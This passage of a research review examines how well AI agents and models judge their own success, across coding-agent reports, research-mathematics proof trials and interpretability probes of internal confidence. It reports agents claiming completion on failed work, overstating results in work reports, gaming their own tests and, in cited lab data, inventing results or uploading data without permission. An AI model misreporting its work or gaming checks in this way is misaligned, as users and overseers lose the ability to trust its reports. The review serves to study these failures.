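Hathidara concentrated on early steps because an attempt's length can reveal its outcome. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, shows how misleading this can be. Agents built on GPT-5.1 were overconfident on all five sets of tasks in that study. Yet when Matsnev multiplied together the confidences from each step of an ALFWorld attempt, the product predicted success with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. Replacing the confidences with random numbers gave 0.92 to 0.94, and dividing one by the number of steps gave 0.96 to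 0.99. Failed attempts ran longer, and a product of numbers below one shrinks as the list grows, so the product could predict success without any self-knowledge.

### Warning signs explained away

Transcripts of long research tasks help show why agents stay confident when the evidence is against them. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took the code behind five machine-learning papers, removed each paper's new method, and asked agents to invent one that beat the older methods. An agent based on GPT-5 succeeded in one of 15 runs.

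In another run, the agent had a hint about the missing method, which was to generate artificial experience for a learning program to practise on. It wrote "Returns should improve substantially" when the program's scores were near zero. Much later it wrote that the "Pipeline is in strong state", when the average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the older method. The generator had never produced any artificial examples, as the log showed at every checkpoint. According to Garikaparthi and colleagues, each optimistic remark followed a code change or a job launch rather than a test.

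Another agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.5, kept waiting for a training job that had crashed. The job's log stopped updating at 12:57, and the agent checked it six times between 20:46 and 22:13 that evening. It wrote that the timestamp was stuck, but suggested that the output was buffered and took rising memory use as a sign of progress.

These passages come from a reading of more than 35 runs, and the paper doesn't count how often agents made equally hopeful remarks shortly before succeeding. They are good evidence that the failure happens but can't reliably show how common it is.

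The same behaviour appears in newer models. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tested nine of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 69 software projects. Each project is a series of 5 to 15 requests. The agent has two to four hours for each request and builds on its own earlier code. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got "not a number" where the documentation specified 0. It accepted the result because the previous release's code also produced it, and stopped with more than three hours left. Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the arguments of an email command to pass a test it had written, which violated the specification in its own folder.

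A test of that kind can only confirm the agent's reading of the task. Public tests can also include too few relevant cases to expose a mistake. Claude Fable 5.1 built a web-page layout engine that passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. The public tests included only two layouts with floating elements, while the hidden tests included 22. In the examples Zeng and colleagues describe, when a run passed the same request, the agent had usually compared its work with something independent, such as an official test suite or the behaviour of the original program.

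### Reports of finished work

Most users never ask an agent for a probability and instead read its final report, which usually says the work is done. Zeng and colleagues classified 2,157 such reports. On requests that failed the hidden checks, the agent reported completion and mentioned no shortcomings 52% of the time. It listed specific failures or missing features in another 26% and left no final report in 19%. Agents rarely stopped for lack of time, since only 12% of failed requests ran to within five minutes of the limit.

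Agents also reported completion without naming a gap on 73% of the requests that passed. If such a report counts as high confidence and everything else as low, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between 73% and 52%, or about 0.6. The signal is real but weak, and its value varies greatly between models:

| Model | Requests that passed | Passed when the agent reported completion and no gap |
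|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 62% |
| Grok 4.7 | 14% | 18% |
| All nine models | 35% | 43% |

The two Claude models named gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed requests, and no other model did so in more than 37%, so a reader learns more from the Claude models' reports.

The strict scoring makes the reports look worse. A request fails if the code misses a single check, so some of these reports described work that was nearly right. Agents also passed 70% of requests after a success but 14% after a failure, so one undetected mistake can lead to several false reports in a row.

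Agents' admissions of failure seem far more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build and improve other agents, then checked the coding agents' final reports against the record of what they had done. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In four of the nine, the agent said that code worked or had passed a check, though the final version had never been run.

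Overstatement is common in everyday use too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. The reports averaged nearly six checkable claims each, so the share of claims that were false or unsupported is much smaller. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

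Many of those claims came after real work. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded to the wrong repository, which the tests could not detect, so the request the user wanted updated was unchanged.

Agents seem to fake success deliberately much less often than they report it falsely. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent set-ups on small coding jobs, each with a shortcut that would make the job look finished. Most set-ups never claimed to be done after taking the shortcut in 12 runs, and the two exceptions, Codex and Gemini CLI, did so twice. Twelve runs can't rule out a substantial rate, since an agent that does this a fifth of the time would still have a 7% chance of never doing it in 12 runs. But the contrast with Yang and colleagues' figure makes sense if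 most false reports come from agents that have misjudged their work rather than agents that know they have skipped it.

The laboratories' own figures mostly concern misconduct. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, quotes the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic released with Claude Fable 5. According to the card, Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. These rates depend heavily on the incentive a test gives a model to mislead, so they don't predict how often reports are false in ordinary use.

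OpenAI used a broader measure for coding tasks by its own staff. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about 0.25% of these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include inventing research results and uploading sensitive data without permission, so the rate for false reports alone must be lower. Neither laboratory's measure is designed to catch an agent that sincerely calls a faulty program complete. When Fable 5.1 reported completion in Zeng and colleagues' projects, the work failed 38% of the time.

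## Trials on research mathematics

A mathematical proof can be checked more conclusively than a program. A program can pass its tests and still be wrong, so a user may discover the fault long after an agent has called the work complete. A proof either establishes its conclusion or has a gap, and experts can usually find out which, as can a computer if the proof is formal. On research problems, a model also can't rely much on familiarity, which may help it with quiz questions, so it has to base its confidence on judging the argument.

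Announced successes are poor evidence of whether a model knows when it has solved a problem, because the failures usually stay private. To measure a success rate that includes failures, Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 of Erdős's open problems and gave five AI systems \$300 per problem to produce a proof or disproof in the proof-checking language Lean. GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of them, and the other four systems settled none. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an OpenAI model solved, at least in part, 372 of a different set of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. With success rates this low, a model that expects to solve half of the problems it tries will be badly overconfident.

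### Forecasts for 87 open conjectures

Khaitan and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. The model was to choose conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions, half of them little known and half moderately well known. On 12 August 2026 it assigned each conjecture a probability. Models from the same family worked on all 100 until 1 September, using web search, computing tools and separate copies to review the work.

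The researchers dropped 13 conjectures from the main analysis. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, and five had faulty or unclear statements. On the other 87, the average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. The model found nine, a success rate of 10.3%.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
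| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model was overconfident in every band, so its expected calibration error of 0.513 equals the gap between the average forecast and the success rate. Its Brier score was 0.351, far worse than the 0.093 it would have scored by forecasting 10.3% on every problem.

The forecasts tended to be higher for problems that the model solved. The AUROC was 0.714, and the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more included four of the nine successes. But the forecasts were much too high, by an average of 0.513, for this ordering to be of much use. Subtracting that average from every forecast would have lowered the Brier score to about 0.087, only slightly better than forecasting the overall success rate for every problem.

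Even the ordering is uncertain, because five of the nine successes came from two groups of closely related problems, so the nine are not independent. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for such groups, using a slightly larger set of 92 problems, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the chance value of 0.5. They also didn't establish that every problem received a similar amount of work. If the copies worked harder on problems with high forecasts, the forecasts would have helped cause the successes they seemed to predict.

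High forecasts often came when the model had found a structure in the problem that it could exploit. Sometimes the structure led to a full solution, and sometimes only to a different unsolved problem. The only 90% forecast concerned the index of a particular minimal hypersurface, a higher-dimensional relative of a soap film. The attempt reduced the question to a set of inequalities that the model could not prove. Khaitan and colleagues describe this as a recurring error, in which the model treats a plausible reduction as a proof.

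### The effect of choosing one's own problems

The gap of 51 points is not an estimate of how overconfident the model is about open problems in general, because the model chose these problems by its own forecasts. Consider an invented model facing 1,000 problems, each of which it has a 10% chance of solving. It can't assess them well, so it gives 5% to 900 of them and 55% to the other 100. Its average forecast is

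$$\frac{900 \times 0.05 + 100 \times 0.55}{1000} = 0.10$$

which is exactly right. But if a researcher asks for problems that it has at least a 50% chance of solving, it will hand over the 100 that it overrated. On those, the average forecast is 55%, the success rate is 10%, and the model looks overconfident by 45 points.

Selection does this only when the forecasts are already unreliable, because a perfectly calibrated model would stay calibrated on the problems it chose. So the study shows that this model's forecasts of 50% or more were far too high in this field. It can't show whether the forecasts below 50% were also too high, or too low, because the model never listed those problems.

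Choosing only problems with high forecasts may also have made the ranking look worse than it is. The test only required the model to order promising problems, and a model might struggle with that even if it can easily separate them from hopeless ones. But the selected list is the one that matters to a mathematician who asks a model what to work on next, because it contains the same overrated problems the mathematician will see.

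### What the model claimed after trying

For 75 of the 87 problems, Khaitan and colleagues record partial progress and no claim of a solution, so the model did not follow its forecasts with dozens of false proofs. Other people settled three more problems after the forecasts. The model had given itself an 85% chance of solving one of the 75, a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid. It reduced the conjecture to the signs of two explicit quantities but didn't establish those signs, so the problem stayed open.

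The model gave final answers to 11 of the 92 problems that were still open at the time of the forecasts. Nine of those answers (82%) settled the intended conjecture. The other two used cases that the researchers' wording had failed to exclude, such as $a=0$. The model's forecasts, by contrast, had been wrong by 51 points.

The nine solutions now have formal proofs, some of which assume geometric facts. But the 82% probably overstates how well the model judges its own work, because a claim counted only after a separate copy of the model had checked it. Khaitan and colleagues don't say how many draft claims the checking copies rejected. If the copies rejected many, the model working alone would have made many false claims. The researchers also didn't ask the model for a probability once it had finished an argument, so the study can't show whether it was as overconfident about wrong proofs as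 it had been beforehand.

### Conjectures drawn at random

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, sampled 200 mathematics preprints at random and took one conjecture from each. This avoided the bias that can arise when a model picks its own problems, since it may pick ones it overrates, or when a researcher picks ones that make a good story. One model tried all 200 conjectures, a second tried those the first had left unresolved, and a third was given the earlier attempts and tried those that remained.

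| Model | Conjectures tried | Claimed solutions | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 82 (41%) | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 26 (22%) | 92 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 17 (18%) | 75 |

The models often abstained. The first prompt encouraged this with a warning that a claim with a gap was "far worse than an honest UNRESOLVED". The later prompts discouraged it with instructions to give a complete proof or counterexample and not to stop because the problem was labelled open or the first approach had failed. The second and third models still left about four-fifths of their conjectures unresolved, but they were given only conjectures that at least one earlier attempt had failed to resolve.

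Nobody knows how many of the 125 claimed solutions are right. A fresh copy of the model that wrote each solution reviewed it, and 84% passed. If the reviewers were correct, about 20 of the claims were false, but a copy can easily repeat the original's mistakes. GPT-6 Astra Pro's 17 solutions all passed, which may mean that they were all correct or that Astra couldn't detect its own errors. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading any of these figures as a rate of solved problems.

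The procedure also lets false claims accumulate over successive rounds. Once one model claims to have settled a conjecture, later models neither attempt it nor check the claim. Suppose none of three models can solve any of a set of conjectures, and each wrongly claims to have settled one in ten of those it attempts. After three rounds, there would be false claims for roughly 27% of the set.

Some of the claims were probably correct but did not address the conjecture as intended. Of the 125 solutions, 70 were counterexamples, including a graph with a single vertex and a group with a single element. Authors rarely intend their conjectures to cover such trivial cases, and the prompts had told the models to read each conjecture as its authors intended. Some responses acknowledged the difficulty in a paragraph headed "Scope", which explained that the example refuted the conjecture exactly as stated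 and listed changes that would rescue it. A mathematician who reads only the verdict "counterexample" would miss that useful warning.

The unresolved attempts contained a median of five to eight proved statements, depending on the round, and Jenne and colleagues write that the attempts give readers the impression that a solution is almost within reach. But neither the length of an attempt nor the number of statements it proved predicted whether the next model would succeed. GPT-6 Astra Pro rejected some of the earlier work altogether, including an inequality at the core of one second-round attempt. Some of the apparent progress was real, though, since seven of the model's 11 proofs built on the earlier attempts.

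### Proofs with one hidden gap

Models behave differently when a prompt only asks for a solution. For *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) collected 77 private problems from research mathematicians. The models can search the web and use mathematical software, and the mathematician who wrote each problem grades the proofs without knowing which model produced them. The team has since extended the test to newer models. GPT-5.4 fully solved 49% of the problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro 46% and Claude Opus 4.6 32%.

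The models almost never declined to give a solution, although the mathematicians strongly preferred an admission of failure to a convincing but mistaken proof. Because the models claimed to solve nearly every problem, their success rates are also roughly the shares of their claims that were right, about half for the best model and a third for Claude Opus 4.6. Models nearly always tried to give a definite answer even to the 23 problems that their authors describe as open research questions, and have so far solved one of them. The grading may encourage wrong claims, since it runs from zero to three points and a wrong proof can't score less than an admission of failure.

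Schmitt and colleagues also report that the typical wrong proof contains a single unjustified assumption or false statement that makes the problem much easier. The model states this step confidently, often as a consequence of a "well-known result", and the rest of the argument may be sound. Different models sometimes take the same shortcut independently, so a user who gets matching proofs from three models may wrongly conclude that the proof is correct.

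Referees for First Proof, a separate series of trials, noticed much the same thing. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI solutions tended to treat routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. Some justified a key claim by appeal to "standard arguments", and some cited papers that didn't contain the result. Careful detail is therefore not a reliable sign that a proof is correct, because it tends to appear in the routine steps.

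A model that can't tell the weak step in a proof from the others would write the same text as a model that was lying about it. Schmitt and colleagues found no evidence that models knew of an error and presented the proof anyway, though they often couldn't see the models' reasoning traces.

### Requests to prove something false

Researchers can measure false claims directly by asking a model to prove a false statement. BrokenArXiv, part of the MathArena testing platform described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), takes a result from the abstract of a recent paper and changes it so that it is false if the paper is right, for example by reversing an implication. The model is then asked to prove the altered statement. It passes if it says that the statement is false or that it can't find a proof, and fails if it offers one. Another model marks the answers, which is easier than usual because it only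 has to recognise whether the answer attempts a proof, not whether the proof is valid.

The table compares the May 2026 scores, inverted to show failures, with scores on ArXivMath, the same platform's set of research questions with definite answers.

| Model | Offered a proof of a false statement | Right on research questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.3% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.3% | 67.0% |
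| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 85.8% | 59.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.3% | 56.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.5% | 58.0% |

Ability alone doesn't explain how often the models offered false proofs. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost equally well on the research questions, but Gemini offered false proofs 21 points more often. GPT-5.5 scored only seven points higher than GPT-5.4 on the questions but offered false proofs less than half as often. OpenAI's changes between the two versions seem to have affected the model's readiness to claim a proof more than its mathematical ability.

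Every statement in the test is false by design, so a model that refused to prove anything would get full marks. The request also implies that the statement is true, which may lead a model to go along with it. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a model invents proofs when someone asks neutrally whether a conjecture holds. They better reflect what happens when a user asks for help proving something they mistakenly believe, which is not rare in research.

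### Seven hundred Erdős problems

In the trial that Feng and colleagues reported in early 2026, the conjectures could be true or false and experts examined the claims. They ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini, on 700 problems that the Erdős database listed as open. Aletheia includes a step in which a model checks candidate solutions, and after this step 212 remained. Human experts could give a clear verdict on 200 of them:

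| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and on the question | 13 | 6.5% |

Most of the 13 turned out to have answers in the literature already, so new solutions were rarer still.

The agent abstained on about 70% of the problems, which greatly reduced the experts' reading. They still had to read more than 14 flawed or irrelevant solutions for every one that answered the question. Nobody graded the solutions that the checking step rejected, so it isn't clear how many of them were correct. If none were, then 1.9% of the 700 first attempts were right, and filtering raised the share to 6.5%. The check would then have had some ability to tell good proofs from bad, but far too little for anyone to rely on it without reading the proof.

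Better checking of arguments would remove many of the 137 flawed solutions but not the other 50, whose mathematics was sound. To avoid those, the agent would need to find out what the question meant.

### First Proof and the cost of a wrong answer

First Proof uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, so a model can't look up the answer, but the referees know that one exists. Every problem has a fairly short proof, at most five pages in the first batch and twelve in the third, so success rates should be higher than on open conjectures, which may be too hard for anyone to prove.

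The first batch, in February 2026, was an informal experiment that anyone could join. The technology site The Sociable reports that public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, and that two of these were correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten. OpenAI thought at least five of them were likely to be correct. It had at first believed a sixth was too, but later changed its mind.

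Aletheia was more selective. Feng and colleagues report in another 2026 paper, *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, that it proposed solutions to six of the ten problems and none to the other four. Most of the experts who assessed them judged all six correct, with disagreement over one. In the Erdős run, only 6.5% of the solutions had answered the question. Part of the improvement probably comes from a newer Gemini model, and part from problems with clear statements and known short proofs. Ten problems is also a small sample. An agent that releases no solution may have recognised that its drafts are wrong, which would show good judgement, or it may have run out of time.

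In the second batch, in June, the organisers ran four systems themselves and had at least two expert referees grade each solution. The systems submitted 39 of a possible 40 solutions, and a technical fault prevented the other. All four systems answered a problem in metric geometry on which none of them made substantial progress. But the rules had asked for ten solutions from each system, so developers had little reason to build a system that could decline to answer.

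The third batch, in October, gave them a reason. First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores for incorrect work, so that giving no answer would be better than giving a wrong one. Suppose that a correct proof earns $a$ points, a wrong one costs $b$, and no answer scores zero. A system whose chance of being right is $q$ gains on average by submitting when

$$qa - (1-q)b > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

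If wrong proofs carry no penalty, a system should always submit. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the correctness scale ran from −1 to 1. If a right proof gains a full point and a wrong one loses a full point, a system should submit only if it is more likely right than wrong. In practice, the break-even probability of being right varied, because a score averaged the opinions of two or three referees and could fall anywhere on the scale.

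| System | Submitted | Correct | Share of submissions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Siege | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| MerLean | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Humanize | 10 | 0 | 0% |

Siege, Anthropic's system built on Claude Opus 5.5, was the only system to withhold any answers. It had fewer correct proofs than MerLean, an academic team's system. With one point for each correct proof and minus one for each wrong one, Siege would have scored 1 and MerLean −2. Which of the two ranks higher therefore depends on how much a wrong proof burdens the person who has to read it.

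The rule alone doesn't explain Siege's restraint, since the other four systems submitted everything in spite of it. It is also unclear whether Siege held back the right problems. Nobody can grade the proofs it didn't submit, and other systems solved all five problems it declined. Two of its five submissions were wrong, so any threshold it used let through a good deal of doubtful work.

GPT-6 Astra and ProofCouncil, a system that combines several companies' models, had less to gain from abstaining because their solutions were usually correct. ProofCouncil got nine out of ten right, so it could have improved its score only by recognizing its one failure and withholding it. Humanize, which runs on the open-weight model Kimi K3, would have gained the most, since all ten of its solutions contained major errors and submitting nothing would have given it a better score.

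### Claims and abstentions compared

The trials differ at least as much in how often models claimed to have solved a problem as in how often those claims were right.

| Trial | Share of problems with a claimed solution | Share of claims that were right | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjectures the model chose | 12% | 82% | Formal proof, with checks on the wording |
| Random conjectures | 63% | Unknown (84% passed review) | Copies of the same models |
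| IMProofBench, GPT-5.4 | Nearly all | About half | Authors of the problems |
| BrokenArXiv, GPT-5.5 | 28% | None, by design | Another model |
| Erdős problems, Aletheia | 30% | 6.5% | Experts |
| First Proof, third batch, GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 70% | Two or three referees |
| First Proof, third batch, Siege | 50% | 60% | Two or three referees |

The models can't be ranked by any column in this table, because the problems, the dates and the amount of checking before a claim all differ. GPT-6 Astra submitted everything in First Proof, so its 70% is its base rate, which it could have reached without being able to tell which of its solutions were correct. But Aletheia's 6.5% on the Erdős problems came after a check that may have more than tripled the share of correct solutions.

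The definition of a right answer matters almost as much. If Feng and colleagues had accepted every sound argument, 31.5% of Aletheia's graded claims would have counted as right instead of 6.5%. For the conjectures that Khaitan and colleagues tested, the figure would have been 100% instead of 82%. The random conjectures probably include many similar cases, since the copies that reviewed them marked a good number of the counterexamples as dependent on imprecise wording.

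Instructions and checking steps seem to have a large effect on whether a model abstains. GPT-5.6 Sol, told that an honest failure was acceptable, left 59% of the random conjectures unresolved, while the models in IMProofBench almost never abstained. The models and problems also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instructions and checking. A better test would give the same model the same problems with and without permission to abstain, then grade the proofs it would have withheld if permitted.

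Only Khaitan and colleagues collected probabilities, and they did so before the work began. The other trials recorded only whether a system claimed to have a solution, so they can't show whether a model is more confident in its correct proofs than in its wrong ones. First Proof's penalty comes closest, because a system that responds sensibly to it submits a proof only when it puts its chance of being right above the break-even point. If the systems responded this way, GPT-6 Astra's ten submissions were reasonable as a group and Humanize's were grossly overconfident. But submissions are not evidence of a system's confidence if its developer never gave it a way to decline.

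## How internal signals and training rewards shape confidence

When a model submits a wrong proof with full confidence, its internal activity may contain nothing that distinguishes the proof from a correct one, or the information may be there but not affect the confidence the model states. If the information exists, researchers can read it out or train the model to report it. Otherwise, the model has to get better at solving or checking the problem, or someone else has to check the answer.

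In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a list of premises. Half of them did, and the other half differed from a valid conclusion by a single edit, such as an added "not". The model preferred "yes" so strongly that it gave that answer every time. But the preference was usually stronger when the conclusion was valid (AUROC 0.89), and a probe on the model's internal activity distinguished valid from invalid conclusions even better (0.96). Requiring a stronger preference for "yes" before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, without any change to the model.

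A second task, about where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid, gave the opposite result. On paths too long for the model to follow without writing anything down, the probe's AUROC was only 0.58, so the model had almost nothing to report. Both explanations can therefore be right, depending on the task. However, the model was making yes-or-no judgements on conclusions the researchers supplied, and a model's own long solutions are harder to study.

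### Training a probe

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, ran six open reasoning models on maths and logic problems with known answers. They cut each reasoning trace wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new approach. Another model found the answer that each piece reached and marked it against the key. For each piece, the researchers also recorded the model's internal activity at the last token, which is a list of up to several thousand numbers. A probe then learned how to weight those numbers. In its simplest form, its estimate that the answer is right is

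$$\hat p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers, $w$ the weights and $b$ a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the estimates fit the marks as closely as possible, and leaves the model itself unchanged. Some of the probes had an extra layer, but this simple form often worked nearly as well.

Most probes had an AUROC above 0.7 on new answers to the same kind of problem, and the best exceeded 0.9. Their calibration errors ranged from 0.01 to 0.14. The table shows how probes for one 8-billion-parameter model performed on other kinds of problem. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the expected calibration error.

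| Probe trained on | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

A probe trained on the AIME scored 0.80 on it, with a calibration error of 0.10. Probes trained on easier maths kept much of their ability to rank AIME answers, but their probabilities were far off. This is a serious limitation for research mathematics, because probes have to be trained on problems with known answers. If the same pattern held for research problems, a probe might still help to decide which proofs to read first, but its probability estimates would be very unreliable.

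*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate what it calls recovering states from failed ones, and tested whether they transferred across 25 reasoning tasks in two models. A probe from one task beat chance on another in 587 of 600 pairings, but mostly by a small margin. When the two tasks were of different types, the average AUROC was 0.65 in one model and 0.62 in the other.

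Zhang and colleagues also used a probe to stop a model once its current answer looked right. This cut the text generated by up to 24% with no loss of accuracy. They conclude that the models had information about correctness but did not use it efficiently. If the probe really detects correctness, this result supports the idea that models fail to report information they have.

### What else a probe can detect

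A probe learns whatever correlates with right answers, including signs that the question is easy. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tried to separate signs of success from signs of an easy question in a small model answering logic questions. The probe used the model's internal activity during only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in attempts that had not yet stated an answer. It predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. But on 1,164 further questions, those probabilities combined with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the internal activity did.

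Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same question, so that the probe could not rely on how hard each question was. The probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time. There were only 73 pairs, but the result suggests that the probe detected more than difficulty. However, a second language model, trained to read the same 48 tokens as ordinary text, did about as well, so much of the information was already in the text.

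Where researchers take the reading also affects how hard the probe's task is. In earlier versions of the work, Kirin's probe used everything before the line that gives the final answer. A later audit found that 56% of the answers already contained the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe was partly checking a finished answer, which is easier than predicting whether the model will get it right.

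Other comparisons also give probes at most a small advantage over visible text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard maths. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, while a program using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. Villuri and colleagues found that ten features of the answer text could match or beat probes when models wrote their answers freely. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the question, but improved predictions of whether a model would refuse to answer or make something up by 7.4 points. The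 larger gain makes sense because refusing is something the model does, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside the model.

Subhnil and colleagues also examined which errors a probe misses. They restarted failed attempts from various points, usually 8 or 16 times, and counted how many continuations reached the right answer. Some attempts had a reasonable chance of success until one step, after which almost no continuation succeeded. In the larger model, the probe gave 81% of these attempts at least a 50% chance of being right, compared with 47% of failed attempts that had remained recoverable throughout.

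Some misses are inevitable with a cutoff of 50%, because most attempts in the study were correct and a calibrated probe will lean towards high numbers. The difference between the two kinds of error is more worrying, because this probe most often missed errors that consist of one false or unjustified step, and the wrong proofs that Schmitt and colleagues described typically depend on such a step. A probe with a different training design missed the other kind more often, so the internal activity does hold some information about these failures. But no single probe located the fatal step more accurately than a rule based only on the length of the trace.

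Internal measures of confidence that need no answer key may also fail to reflect a large change in difficulty. Gani and colleagues found that the reasoning model QwQ-32B answered 87% of AIME problems correctly, but only 11% of very hard expert questions. Their three measures of internal confidence fell only from 0.89 to 0.82, from 0.80 to 0.61, and from 0.79 to 0.70. None of these measures is a probability of being right, so their absolute values mean little. But a model that reported any of them perfectly would still give readers only a weak warning that it was now getting about nine in ten questions wrong.

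### How a stated confidence forms

A model could work out its confidence only when asked, or it could assess each answer automatically and retrieve the assessment later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for the second possibility, mainly in Gemma 3 27B answering trivia questions. The assessment appears at the line break straight after the answer, before the model reaches the point where it gives a rating. When the researchers replaced the activity at that line break in a high-confidence answer with activity from a low-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, though the question and answer had not changed. Blocking the model's attention to the question and answer while it produced the rating had no larger effect than a control condition.

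The stored assessment reflects more than how probable the model's words were. Those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38%. However, stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than average word probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed the same model its own trivia answers and asked whether each was correct. It approved 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. Overall, 75.5% of its answers were right, compared with about 82% of those it approved. Rejection was more informative, because about 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong. Similarly, coding agents' admissions of failure were more reliable than their claims of success.

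Among the wrong answers, a probe at the line break predicted which ones the model would reject, with an AUROC of 0.96. However, it was predicting the model's verdict, which was wrong for two-thirds of these answers. The probe also weakly predicted which corrections would succeed (AUROC 0.61), while stated confidence and word probabilities did not predict this at all. The model may therefore have a little information about its ability to correct itself that it doesn't express.

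The strongest evidence that models misreport their confidence comes from *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026). Miao and Ungar trained two probes on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and the other to predict the confidence it would state. The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the information for good calibration but don't use it when stating their confidence.

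They then used the first probe to set a target for each question and adjusted the model's activity until its stated confidence was near the target. On MATH problems, calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. The improvement shows that the internal activity contained useful information that was missing from the model's original stated confidence. But the probe used activity from before the model began its answer to predict its success rate over 50 attempts. It therefore estimated how hard each question was for the model and did not assess whether a particular finished answer was wrong.

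The unrelated patterns are weaker evidence than they seem, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular, and two signals can rise and fall together even if their directions differ. Miao and Ungar partly address this by comparing ten directions for each signal, and they found these about as far apart as random ones.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced inflated confidence to a small set of components in two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama. Adjusting ten of these components in Qwen reduced calibration error on one set of trivia questions from 0.49 to 0.11. In Llama, replacing the components' activity with a fixed average reduced it from 0.57 to 0.02. Brier scores also improved, but both measures improve when an overconfident model lowers all its confidence scores. The results are good evidence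 that particular components raise confidence, but much weaker evidence that the adjusted models can distinguish their correct answers from their wrong ones.

### Reports about internal states

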